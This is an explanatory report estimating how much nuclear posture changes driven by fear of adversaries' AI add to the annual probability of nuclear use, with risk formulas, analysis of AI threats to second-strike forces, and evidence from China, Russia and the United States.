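# How much nuclear posture changes driven by fear of AI raise the annual probability of nuclear use

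## What is being estimated

A state's nuclear posture is how it arms, deploys and readies its nuclear forces, together with its rules on who may order their use. Some states may change their posture because they fear that an adversary's artificial intelligence (AI) might find their hidden missiles or disable the networks that control them. The quantity being estimated is how much such changes add to the yearly chance of nuclear use. It equals the yearly chance in the world as it stands minus the yearly chance in a world where no state has changed its posture out of that fear and everything else is the same. Nobody can observe the second world, and even the actual world provides few cases to count, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war.

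Nuclear use here means any launch or explosion of a state's nuclear weapon other than in a test. It excludes bombs that terrorists build themselves, since no state's posture governs those bombs.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use. About 4,012 were with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China probably keeps the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so moving to higher alert would be a very different change for China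 than for Russia.

### Posture and the four changes at issue

The political scientist Vipin Narang shaped much of the current idea of nuclear posture. In *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), he uses the term for the capabilities, deployment patterns and command procedures with which a state manages its nuclear weapons. He argues that deterrence and stability are affected by a state's posture as well as by its possession of nuclear weapons. He tests this in South Asia, where Pakistan changed its posture in 1998 and India did not.

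Much of a state's nuclear posture exists to protect its second-strike force, the weapons it expects to survive an enemy's first strike and use to retaliate. An enemy who expects retaliation has little reason to strike. States usually rely on submarines for this force because they are hard to find. Missiles in fixed silos are more exposed, and Kristensen and Korda note that leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to fire them early to avoid losing them. A state that loses confidence in its second-strike force has four main ways to respond.

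A nuclear-armed state can shorten the time between an order and a launch by raising its alert level, for example by mating warheads to missiles in peacetime.

A state can plan to launch on warning, after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Definitions of the term vary, which affects the estimates. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) reserve "launch on warning" for acting on one type of sensor, either satellite or radar, and use "launch under attack" for waiting until both agree. Waiting filters out more false alarms but shortens decision time, the minutes leaders have between a credible warning and the last moment to launch before impact. Decision time can be as long as half an hour for a missile from another continent and effectively zero for one from a submarine close to the coast. China appears to be building satellites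 and radars that would check each other, so the posture that Kristensen and Korda describe as a move toward launch on warning would count as launch under attack under the 2013 paper's definitions.

A state can build more weapons so that more would survive an attack. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, and in 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260.

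A state can also predelegate the authority to use nuclear weapons, giving it in advance to someone below the head of state or government. The state can then still retaliate if an enemy kills its leader or cuts the lines of communication, but more people are able to start a nuclear war.

None of these changes necessarily raises the total risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) points out that high alert is meant to deter attack but also makes an accidental launch more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how probable each kind of nuclear use was to begin with, so the estimate has to treat each kind separately.

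### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate use

Nuclear use is inadvertent when leaders order a launch because they wrongly believe they are under nuclear attack. In 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russia like an incoming nuclear missile. Had Russia fired back, its leaders would have started a war while believing they were retaliating. How close Russia came to launching is disputed, as it is for most such incidents. Baum and colleagues cite one review that finds many near misses and another that finds no close call since 1945.

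Accidental or unauthorised use happens when a weapon launches or explodes through technical failure, or when someone fires it without valid orders. No nuclear weapon has yet exploded by accident. The best-known case that may have come close to an unauthorised launch occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American forces dropped depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, the submarine never came near to firing. Predelegation blurs this category because giving a commander authority in advance makes an otherwise unauthorised launch authorised. Classifying the launch then depends on what the commander believed.

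Deliberate use is an order given on a broadly correct picture of events. The American attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only examples. Deliberate use can also include decisions made under pressure. For example, a conventional campaign against submarines might unintentionally endanger the other side's nuclear-armed boats, and that side might fire its nuclear weapons before it can lose them. Baum and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, because neither side wanted it. It still counts as deliberate use, because the leaders who gave the order knew that no nuclear attack was under way.

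### Rates, relative risk and attributable share

The convenient unit is the annual rate, r, the expected number of events in a year. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−r)

and over t years it is 1 − e^(−rt). Baum and colleagues work through some values. A rate of 1 a year gives a 63% chance in any one year, a rate of 0.1 gives 9.5%, and a rate of 0.01 gives 1.0%. At low rates, then, the rate and the annual probability are nearly the same number. Low rates still accumulate: 0.01 a year becomes a 9.5% chance over a decade and 63% over a century.

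Rates from separate causes can also be added together, while probabilities can be added only approximately. Barrett and colleagues calculate a total rate by multiplying the rate of each triggering event by the chance that every later safeguard fails, then adding the results. In an invented example, serious false alarms happen twice a year and one in a thousand leads to a launch, which gives a rate of 0.002 per year. If all other routes to nuclear use contribute 0.008, the total is 0.010.

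If a posture change doubles the chance that a false alarm ends in a launch, the false-alarm part rises from 0.002 to 0.004 and the total from 0.010 to 0.012. Relative risk is the rate with the change divided by the rate without it, so it is 2 for false-alarm launches but only 1.2 for nuclear use as a whole. Because a large effect on one route can be a modest effect on the total, estimating the total effect also requires some idea of how large that route was before the change.

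The attributable share is the part of the total rate that would vanish if the cause were absent:

attributable share = 1 − 1 / relative risk

A relative risk of 1.2 gives a share of 17%, which is the extra 0.002 divided by the new total of 0.012. The share exceeds one half only if the relative risk exceeds 2. The formula comes from epidemiology, and *Attributable risk from distributed lag models*, an article on statistical method, gives the equivalent form (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The formula compares the same population in two situations that differ only in exposure.

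### From fear of AI to added risk

An AI-motivated posture change is one that a state would not have made, or would have made later or on a smaller scale, without fear of an adversary's AI. Getting from there to a yearly risk takes three numbers for each state and each type of change:

- p, the chance that the state makes the change;
- f, the part of the change that is due to fear of AI;
- k, the relative risk of nuclear use once the change is in place.

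If r₀ is the rate without the change, the expected addition due to fear of AI is

added rate = r₀ × p × f × (k − 1)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that r₀ is 1% a year, the posture change has a 50% chance of happening, fear of AI accounts for a fifth of that chance, and the change multiplies the rate by k = 1.5. The expected rate is then 1.25% a year, compared with 1.20% without the fear. Fear of AI therefore adds 0.05 percentage points, and the attributable share is 4%, well below the 33% calculated from k alone.

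Of the three, f is probably the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on the year. If fear of AI leads a state to adopt launch on warning in 2027 instead of 2032, it accounts for all of the change until 2032 and none of it afterwards. Summing over several changes is also difficult because they interact. For example, launch on warning is of little use to a state whose missiles are not already on alert.

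Attributable shares for different causes can sum to more than 100%, as Levine (2006) explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, a critique written for public-health researchers. If a heart attack required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, removing either would have prevented it, so the whole effect is attributed to each. Similarly, a state might adopt launch on warning only because it fears both AI and missile defences, with neither fear sufficient alone. Each fear would then have an f of 1, and adding the two would be a mistake. Levine also observes that defining a cause more broadly generally raises its share without adding any knowledge. If "fear of AI" included every worry about better sensors, f would rise for that reason alone.

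Her main complaint is that a share means little until someone says what would remove the cause while leaving everything else unchanged. The complaint applies here because a treaty that stopped AI from tracking submarines would remove the fear but also make the submarines safer. The difference defined at the outset compares the actual world with one that has the same AI but not the posture changes. If an adversary's AI has made a state's forces vulnerable, the comparison world contains a vulnerable state that has done nothing about it. That state may be a more tempting target, so the difference could in principle be negative.

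### Outcomes that are not interchangeable

Published estimates of "nuclear risk" cover different events. Barrett and colleagues model a launch by the United States or Russia in response to mistaken signs of attack by the other. Their base case has a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. These figures exclude deliberate attacks and any nuclear use by India, Pakistan or North Korea. Anyone who accepts the 2% must therefore put the annual chance of any nuclear use at 2% or higher, but can't tell from the model how much higher.

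Forecasting studies tend to ask about nuclear use that kills some minimum number of people. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute, in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, asked about nuclear use that killed more than 1,000 people, and asked separate questions about nuclear catastrophe and human extinction. A single small weapon fired at troops in a desert would count as nuclear use but might not meet any of these thresholds. The forecasts also cover a span of years, so they need to be converted to annual probabilities. For example, a 5% chance over 20 years is about 0.26% a year if the rate is constant.

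A 2008 model by the engineer Martin Hellman, which Baum and colleagues reproduce, illustrates how much the probability of nuclear use can differ from that of full-scale nuclear war. In the model, events that could set off a crisis like the Cuban one occur at a rate of 0.06 a year, and about a third of them lead to such a crisis. Between 10% and 50% of these crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and between 10% and 50% of those uses grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a rate of roughly 0.2% to 1% a year for nuclear use by this route and 0.02% to 0.5% for full-scale war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also separates the probability of nuclear use from that of subsequent escalation.

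A relative risk estimated for one outcome cannot be applied to another. A larger arsenal might hardly affect whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon but make 10 million deaths much more likely if someone does.

### Errors made by AI itself

AI can raise the risk of nuclear use without any state changing its posture out of fear. A model in or near a warning system might misread data, and the mistake could spread through connected systems to officers who trust the machine too much. Shanahan (2025) discusses this danger at length in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He also warns that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers could undermine a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Only this second danger involves fear of an adversary's AI. The estimate therefore excludes errors made by AI in warning or command systems, unless a state installed the AI because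 it feared falling behind a rival that had done so. Those errors count because the AI would not have been there without the fear.

It is unclear how much the exception covers at present. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems, hoping to decide faster than an opponent. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see less urgency in the United States, where nuclear applications are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems is mostly used for support jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, though they stress how secret these systems are. If they are right, errors of this kind add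 little to the estimate for now.

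## Why fear of AI could change nuclear posture, and whether it has

How much of a posture change is due to fear of AI depends first on what governments think an adversary's AI could do to their weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to do at once to disarm a nuclear-armed state: prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine, every mobile launcher and every silo, shoot down anything still launched, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been unaffordable rather than impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same.

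His evidence on cost comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, administration took 21% or 22%, and production took 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks they could fall a long way, because much of the price of an aerospace component pays for engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. People would still have to weld, assemble and launch the hardware, and his forecast does not rely on better robots.

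### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine, even at night or through cloud. Satellites with lasers might find even a stationary submarine if it is within about 200 metres of the surface and the weather is clear. Both kinds of satellite would detect submarines only intermittently, so Pimpale expects underwater drones to track them continuously. The radar satellites could also look for the truck-mounted missiles that Russia and China would disperse in a crisis. AI would help to design and build the satellites and drones cheaply, steer the drones and analyse the data.

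A state that expected an enemy to find its hidden weapons could build more of them, add other kinds, or plan to launch on warning. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes these responses and collects evidence that experts in several countries fear AI could expose hidden weapons. In 2018, two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. A British parliamentary committee accepted in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. In 2024, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose American missile submarines. It recommended that the United States build mobile land-based missiles, which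 the Tsinghua scholars had feared AI could find.

There are good physical reasons to doubt that the oceans will become transparent. Seawater absorbs radar waves and, within a few hundred metres, laser light. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise only if the signal reaches the sensor. Detection in Pimpale's own account also depends on a visible wake, a clear sky for the lasers, and underwater drones that are much better than today's at operating alone. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028.

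A state can also make its forces harder to find. A submarine can weaken its wake by going slower or deeper. The Department of Defense's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, says China is probably developing jammers to blind radar satellites and so protect its forces on the ground. China already has lasers and missiles that can damage or destroy satellites. A state with such countermeasures has less need to change its nuclear posture, although using them early in a crisis could look like preparation for war.

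### Attacks on command networks

Even a hidden missile can't be used if the order to fire never arrives. Su and colleagues warn that AI could strengthen cyber operations against nuclear command networks before any missile is launched. They also note that Chinese and American experts, in talks with each other, said attacks on systems with both military and civilian uses are dangerous even when the attacker has no nuclear purpose. Third parties might carry out such attacks to provoke a conflict. American allies such as Japan may want tools for disrupting an enemy's nuclear command system, so China and North Korea would have to consider more than one potential attacker.

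Predelegation is the posture change that addresses this fear most directly. Launch on warning also addresses it, because the launch order goes out before an attack can cut the lines of communication.

Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. He expects AI to find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay the system, or to make its operators trust it less, and cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software vulnerabilities. Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and according to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, where participants discussed the search for such flaws as a use of AI that might lower nuclear risk. Attackers can also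 hardly rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it.

Fear of cyber attack may nonetheless be hard to dispel, because a government cannot verify that its own network is free of intruders the way it can count an enemy's satellites.

### Missile defence and a lead in weapons research

Missile defences matter because they reduce the number of weapons an attacker has to destroy on the ground. Historically, they have cost more than the missiles they are meant to stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so one side can always add missiles for less than the other spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and regards the American Golden Dome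 programme as a step in that direction.

Defence would cost more than the example suggests, because satellites in low orbit are always moving and only a small fraction of them are within reach of a launch site at any moment. If that fraction were one in 20, an invented figure, the defender would have to buy 20 interceptors for each missile it wanted to stop. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2 million, twice the price of the missile. Missiles can also carry decoys, which are much cheaper than warheads.

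The natural response to better defences is to build more warheads. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan has worked on fitting several warheads to each of its medium-range missiles, partly to get past Indian defences that incorporate AI. This is the closest to a documented case of an arsenal changing because of a rival's AI. But the evidence is commentary by strategic analysts, and Pakistan would have had a reason to counter Indian missile defences even without AI.

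A sudden lead in weapons research would pose a more general threat, because the state falling behind would not know which weapon to prepare for. Pimpale expects that state to enlarge its nuclear arsenal and raise its alert level before the gap opens, and perhaps to sabotage its rival's AI projects or chip supply. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains why leaders might fear falling behind in AI more than having fewer nuclear weapons. China has long deterred the United States with a much smaller arsenal, now about 16% as large, but few leaders would feel safe with 16% of a rival's AI capability, because many believe that whoever falls behind in AI will never catch up.

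But research threatens a missile force only once someone turns it into hardware. Satellite constellations and interceptor fleets take years to build, and other states can watch the launches. A state that fears a breakthrough would probably have time to respond to the weapons themselves, although Pimpale argues that each response would cost it more than the leader spent.

### The certainty an attacker would need

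An attacker has to succeed against nearly every weapon. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of six submarines and a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, with every outcome independent. These are invented figures, and generous ones. The chance of destroying all the submarines is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

and the chance of destroying all the launchers is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The chance of doing both is about 27%, so something would survive to retaliate nearly three times out of four. One submarine can be enough, because each of China's Jin-class boats carries up to 12 missiles.

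In reality, the outcomes would be linked, because a technique that located one submarine would probably locate others. This makes complete success more likely than the calculation implies, but it also means that one undetected flaw in the technique could save the whole fleet. Good missile defences would let the attacker tolerate a few surviving submarines, but its leaders would still have to risk their cities on a combination of systems that nobody had used together in war.

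### How belief can change posture by itself

States might change their posture even if the sceptics are right about all of this. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers, neither gap existed, but belief in both contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. AI is harder to assess than bombers or missiles, which observers can count. Tests of AI models are disputed, and no one knows how well their results predict performance in battle.

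Military planning tends to magnify such doubts. A new missile force takes many years to build, so planners have to act on a forecast of what the enemy will be able to do when it is finished. Overestimating the enemy's AI wastes money, but underestimating it may leave them without a deterrent, so a cautious planner may guard against a threat that is probably not real.

To change nuclear posture, though, fear of AI has to reach the people who set it and compete with their other worries. The fears that Su and colleagues collect come mostly from academics, laboratory analysts and retired officers. Governments' actions are better evidence of how much those fears matter.

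### Nuclear forces since the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side a total of 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Russia says it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) says Washington never formally replied. On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The two sentences they agreed on nuclear weapons do not mention AI.

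The figures below are from Lewis, except for the Chinese stockpile, which is the Department of Defense's estimate. The American and Russian launcher totals are the last the two countries exchanged.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | Ability to launch before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (September 2023) | 659 (September 2022) | Long established |
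| Russia | About 4,600 (March 2026) | 540 (September 2022) | Long established |
| China | Low 600s (end of 2024) | About 492 (2025) | In development |

If China loaded every launcher it has, its total would rise to about 642, so all three states could stay under the old limit of 700 without dismantling anything. But the Arms Control Association describes all three as trying to fill perceived gaps in deterrence by deploying more long-range weapons and fielding tactical weapons for regional wars.

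Su and colleagues go further, writing that emerging technologies "such as AI" are in large part driving modernisation in nearly all nuclear-armed states. They do not separate AI from the other technologies, though hypersonic missiles and better satellites would matter without it. Separating them requires asking when each change began, what reasons the government gave, and whether another explanation fits the facts equally well.

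### China

China's warning posture is changing more than either of the other two states'. The Department of Defense believes that in 2024 China made progress toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is similar to launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In December 2024, the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. It has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos.

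The arsenal has grown rapidly too. In 2020, the Department of Defense put the number of warheads in the low 200s and expected it to double within a decade. By the end of 2024 the number was in the low 600s, and the department still expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

American officials have some interest in making China look threatening, and the Chinese government accuses them of doing so. Responding to the 2025 report, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that Washington wanted a pretext for upgrading its own forces. He said China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required by national security" and takes part in no arms race, The Edge Singapore reported. Independent estimates of China's stockpile are close to the American ones, so there is little doubt that it is growing. But the Chinese government does not acknowledge a build-up, so it offers no explanation for one, and Lin's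 statement does not indicate whether AI plays a part.

The Department of Defense infers two motives for China's nuclear developments. One is China's old aim of deterring a nuclear first strike and nuclear coercion. The other, which the Department considers increasingly important, is discouraging other countries from intervening in a conventional war, for instance over Taiwan. Its account of these developments does not mention fear of AI.

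The timing is consistent with AI having had a small influence on China's nuclear posture, but not a large one. China's interest in launching before impact predates widespread concern about military AI. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, already discussed it in 2013. By 2020, Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force colonel, was claiming that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. The Tsinghua paper on tracking mobile launchers appeared in 2018, before most of the growth in warheads, so AI could have contributed to the build-up. But by then, missile defences and precision conventional weapons had given China reason to build up for decades.

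China's choice of weapons does not clearly show whether fear of AI has changed its posture. A state that expected AI to find its mobile launchers might well turn to silos, whose locations are no secret, and plan to fire from them on warning. The jammers against radar satellites are consistent with the same fear. But silos would also appeal to a state that wanted to enlarge its force quickly or was worried about ordinary satellites. China is also still investing in missile submarines, so it does not appear to have concluded that AI will soon make them easy to find, although its newer submarine missiles have a longer range, which allows the boats to stay closer to home. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China fired a missile from one of these submarines more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific.

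China's warhead production slowed in 2024 while AI was advancing quickly, which is weak evidence against fear of AI being the main reason for its build-up. The evidence is weak because production takes years to respond to a decision, and China has had delays with the reactors that would make its plutonium.

Xi Jinping's anticorruption campaign explains the changes in China's nuclear command more simply than fear of AI does. In that campaign, Xi has dismissed two commanders of the Rocket Force and many other senior officers, and has brought in replacements from the navy and air force. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, he still holds the authority to launch nuclear weapons. There is no sign that he has predelegated it, whether from fear of AI or for any other reason. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none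 of which concerned nuclear decisions.

One way to estimate f is to ask how much later China would have made these changes if its leaders did not fear American AI. If that fear brought the new warning posture forward by zero to two years, it would account for 0% to 20% of the change, averaged over a decade. The upper end requires that the worries of Chinese experts reached the leadership and affected its schedule, which is plausible but undocumented. For warhead numbers, 0% to 10% seems reasonable, since the connection with AI is looser and other motives explain the growth well. Both ranges are judgements, and a single Chinese planning document could show that they are wrong.

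### Russia

Russia's early-warning network and its ability to launch before incoming missiles land both date from the Cold War. Fear of AI cannot have caused a posture adopted decades earlier, so it contributes nothing to the risk from that posture unless it has kept Russia from relaxing it. Nothing suggests that Russia was about to do so.

However, American intelligence agencies say that Russia is modernising its nuclear forces despite several failed tests of new systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The report puts Russia's strategic arsenal at about 2,600 warheads. Russia has about 1,770 warheads deployed, roughly the same number as the United States. When Vladimir Putin unveiled several of the new systems in March 2018, he said they were an answer to American missile defences. The United States had left the treaty restricting those defences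 in 2002, long before anyone proposed using modern AI to improve them.

Russia also revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, extending possible nuclear use to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state that has a nuclear state's support. That description fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers closely enough that the revision seems to need no other explanation.

Russia, by contrast, has already suffered the kind of attack that other states fear. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some of them guided by AI, damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. This makes Russia an obvious candidate to adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture in response to AI-enabled weapons. Yet after those attacks it offered to stay within the New START limits, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed it urgently needed more weapons to survive. The limits do not cover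 tactical weapons or alert levels, so the offer does not rule out changes to either.

Su and colleagues note that Russia has taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, so there is no stated motive to test. Any range for its new weapons would have little evidence to support it. Anyone who needs a number for a calculation could use 0% to 5%, but the 5% reflects the lack of evidence and is not a measurement.

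### The United States

The United States has long had the option of launching its land-based missiles before an attack lands. US officials usually call this option launch under attack. It has not changed, so fear of AI has added nothing to it.

The number and type of weapons may soon change. With New START gone, the United States could put more warheads on its existing missiles, which is known as uploading. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) was still urging the administration to do this in October 2026. The Pentagon is also reviewing how large its forces need to be and whether it needs more theatre weapons, meaning weapons for use within a region. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the work on theatre options concentrates on existing warheads and delivery systems. By September, officials were previewing a push for tactical weapons,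 according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

The stated reason for all this is that the United States must now deter two large nuclear powers at once. Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, made that argument to Congress in *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2026). According to an official account from Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, he was also concerned about the strain of replacing land, sea and air forces at the same time and about the end of New START. The argument about two rivals had already appeared in a congressional commission's 2023 report and the Defense Department's 2024 guidance on nuclear employment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Both documents date from a period of rapid AI progress, so timing alone does not rule out AI as a factor,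 but the growth of China's arsenal explains their argument without it.

The best evidence for a direct effect of AI is the Livermore report recommending mobile missiles. The United States still has no such missiles, so this remains a proposal. The other possible example is fear of drones. After Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress that he was concerned about similar vulnerabilities at home. For about a week in March 2026, unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which houses three squadrons of nuclear-capable bombers. A Pentagon council has endorsed new requirements for dealing with this threat. But better protection for air bases is not one of the posture changes that make nuclear use more likely.

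Fear of AI could also affect American forces indirectly, through China. If fear of American AI accounts for up to 10% of China's build-up, and China's build-up accounts for between half and all of an American increase, then fear of AI accounts for at most 5% to 10% of the American increase. This assumes that the United States responds in proportion to what China builds, which is doubtful. American planners would still see China as a second major rival if its arsenal were one-tenth smaller, and they might respond in the same way. Since the direct effect is close to zero, the share of the American increase due to fear of AI is between 0% and 10%, and probably less than 5%.

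## The annual risk before any adjustment for AI

The risk added by fear of AI is proportional to r₀, the rate of nuclear use without the posture change. A given change adds ten times as much risk if r₀ is 1% a year as if it is 0.1%, and published estimates of r₀ differ by more than a factor of ten. Some are based on the absence of nuclear war since 1945, some on the history of crises, and others on expert judgement.

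### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear use were the same every year, at p, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be

(1 − p)⁸¹

If the annual probability of nuclear use is p, the chance of 81 years without any is (1 − p)⁸¹. This is 92% if p is 0.1%, 44% if p is 1%, 8% if p is 3%, and about one in 5,000 if p is 10%. The record therefore almost rules out 10%, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so it does little to help choose between those two. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would have a 5% chance of occurring, which is about 3.6%.

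A best estimate also needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of p seemed before anyone looked at the record. Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of each value by the chance of seeing the record if that value were true. The average of the resulting distribution is the estimate. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and after n years without an event its estimate is

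1 / (n + 2) = 1/83 ≈ 1.2% a year

The Jeffreys prior, a common choice among statisticians, puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%. Its estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1) = 0.5/82 ≈ 0.6% a year

The first figure is double the second only because the two use different priors, and neither prior is very reasonable. Under the uniform prior, a yearly chance above 50% was as likely in 1945 as one below it. Giving equal weight to each tenfold range between 0.001% and 10% would instead yield about 0.2%.

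All of these figures assume that the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, but it varies. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and now nine states have them. Hellman estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. When the risk varies this much, the record limits the sum of the yearly chances but is weak evidence about any one of them. If the chance of nuclear use in 2026 had been 5%, the year would still have passed without it 19 times out of 20.

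Leaving out the Cold War years because they seem out of date more than doubles the estimate. The 35 years without nuclear use since the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991 give 2.7% a year under the uniform prior, and the upper bound rises to 8.2%. Many people would consider this period safer than the Cold War, but the estimate is higher because there are fewer years to count.

The record is also subject to a selection effect, because few people might be left to study it after a full-scale nuclear war. The effect matters less for a single use, which most of the world would survive.

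### Estimates from the history of crises

Hellman tries to learn more from the record by looking at how close the years without nuclear use came to disaster. He compares nuclear deterrence with the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000 and so appeared to be the safest airliner. But its tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The 2000 crash began this way. An analyst who had studied the tyre failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

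Hellman's 2008 model, which puts nuclear use at 0.2% to 1% a year, applies the same idea to crises over Cuba. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, Hellman (2012) identifies three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off such a crisis: the placing of American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years give the model's rate of 0.06 a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, which gives the model's one-in-three chance that such an event leads to one.

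The number of triggering events cancels out when the two are multiplied:

(3/50) × (1/3) = 1/50

If Hellman had found ten such events, the answer would still have been one crisis in 50 years. He has since merged the two steps because he thinks fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. But the estimate still rests on a single crisis, so it is very uncertain. The standard 95% interval for one event in 50 years runs from about one crisis every nine years to one every 2,000.

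Hellman based his estimate of the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use on what the participants said. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman chose a range of 10% to 50%, discounting Bundy and Dillon because they did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. That is a good reason to choose a figure above 1%, but it doesn't establish 10% as the minimum.

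Much of the disagreement about r₀ is about how likely this one crisis was to end in nuclear war. The 1962 crisis adds 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points to the average annual risk over 81 years if Kennedy was right and the war would have been nuclear, but only 0.01 points if Bundy was right.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. It is a lower bound only if his odds of escalation are not too high. In his later chapter, Hellman gives the 2008 paper's range for these odds as 1% to 50%, which would reduce the bottom of his estimate for nuclear use to 0.02% a year.

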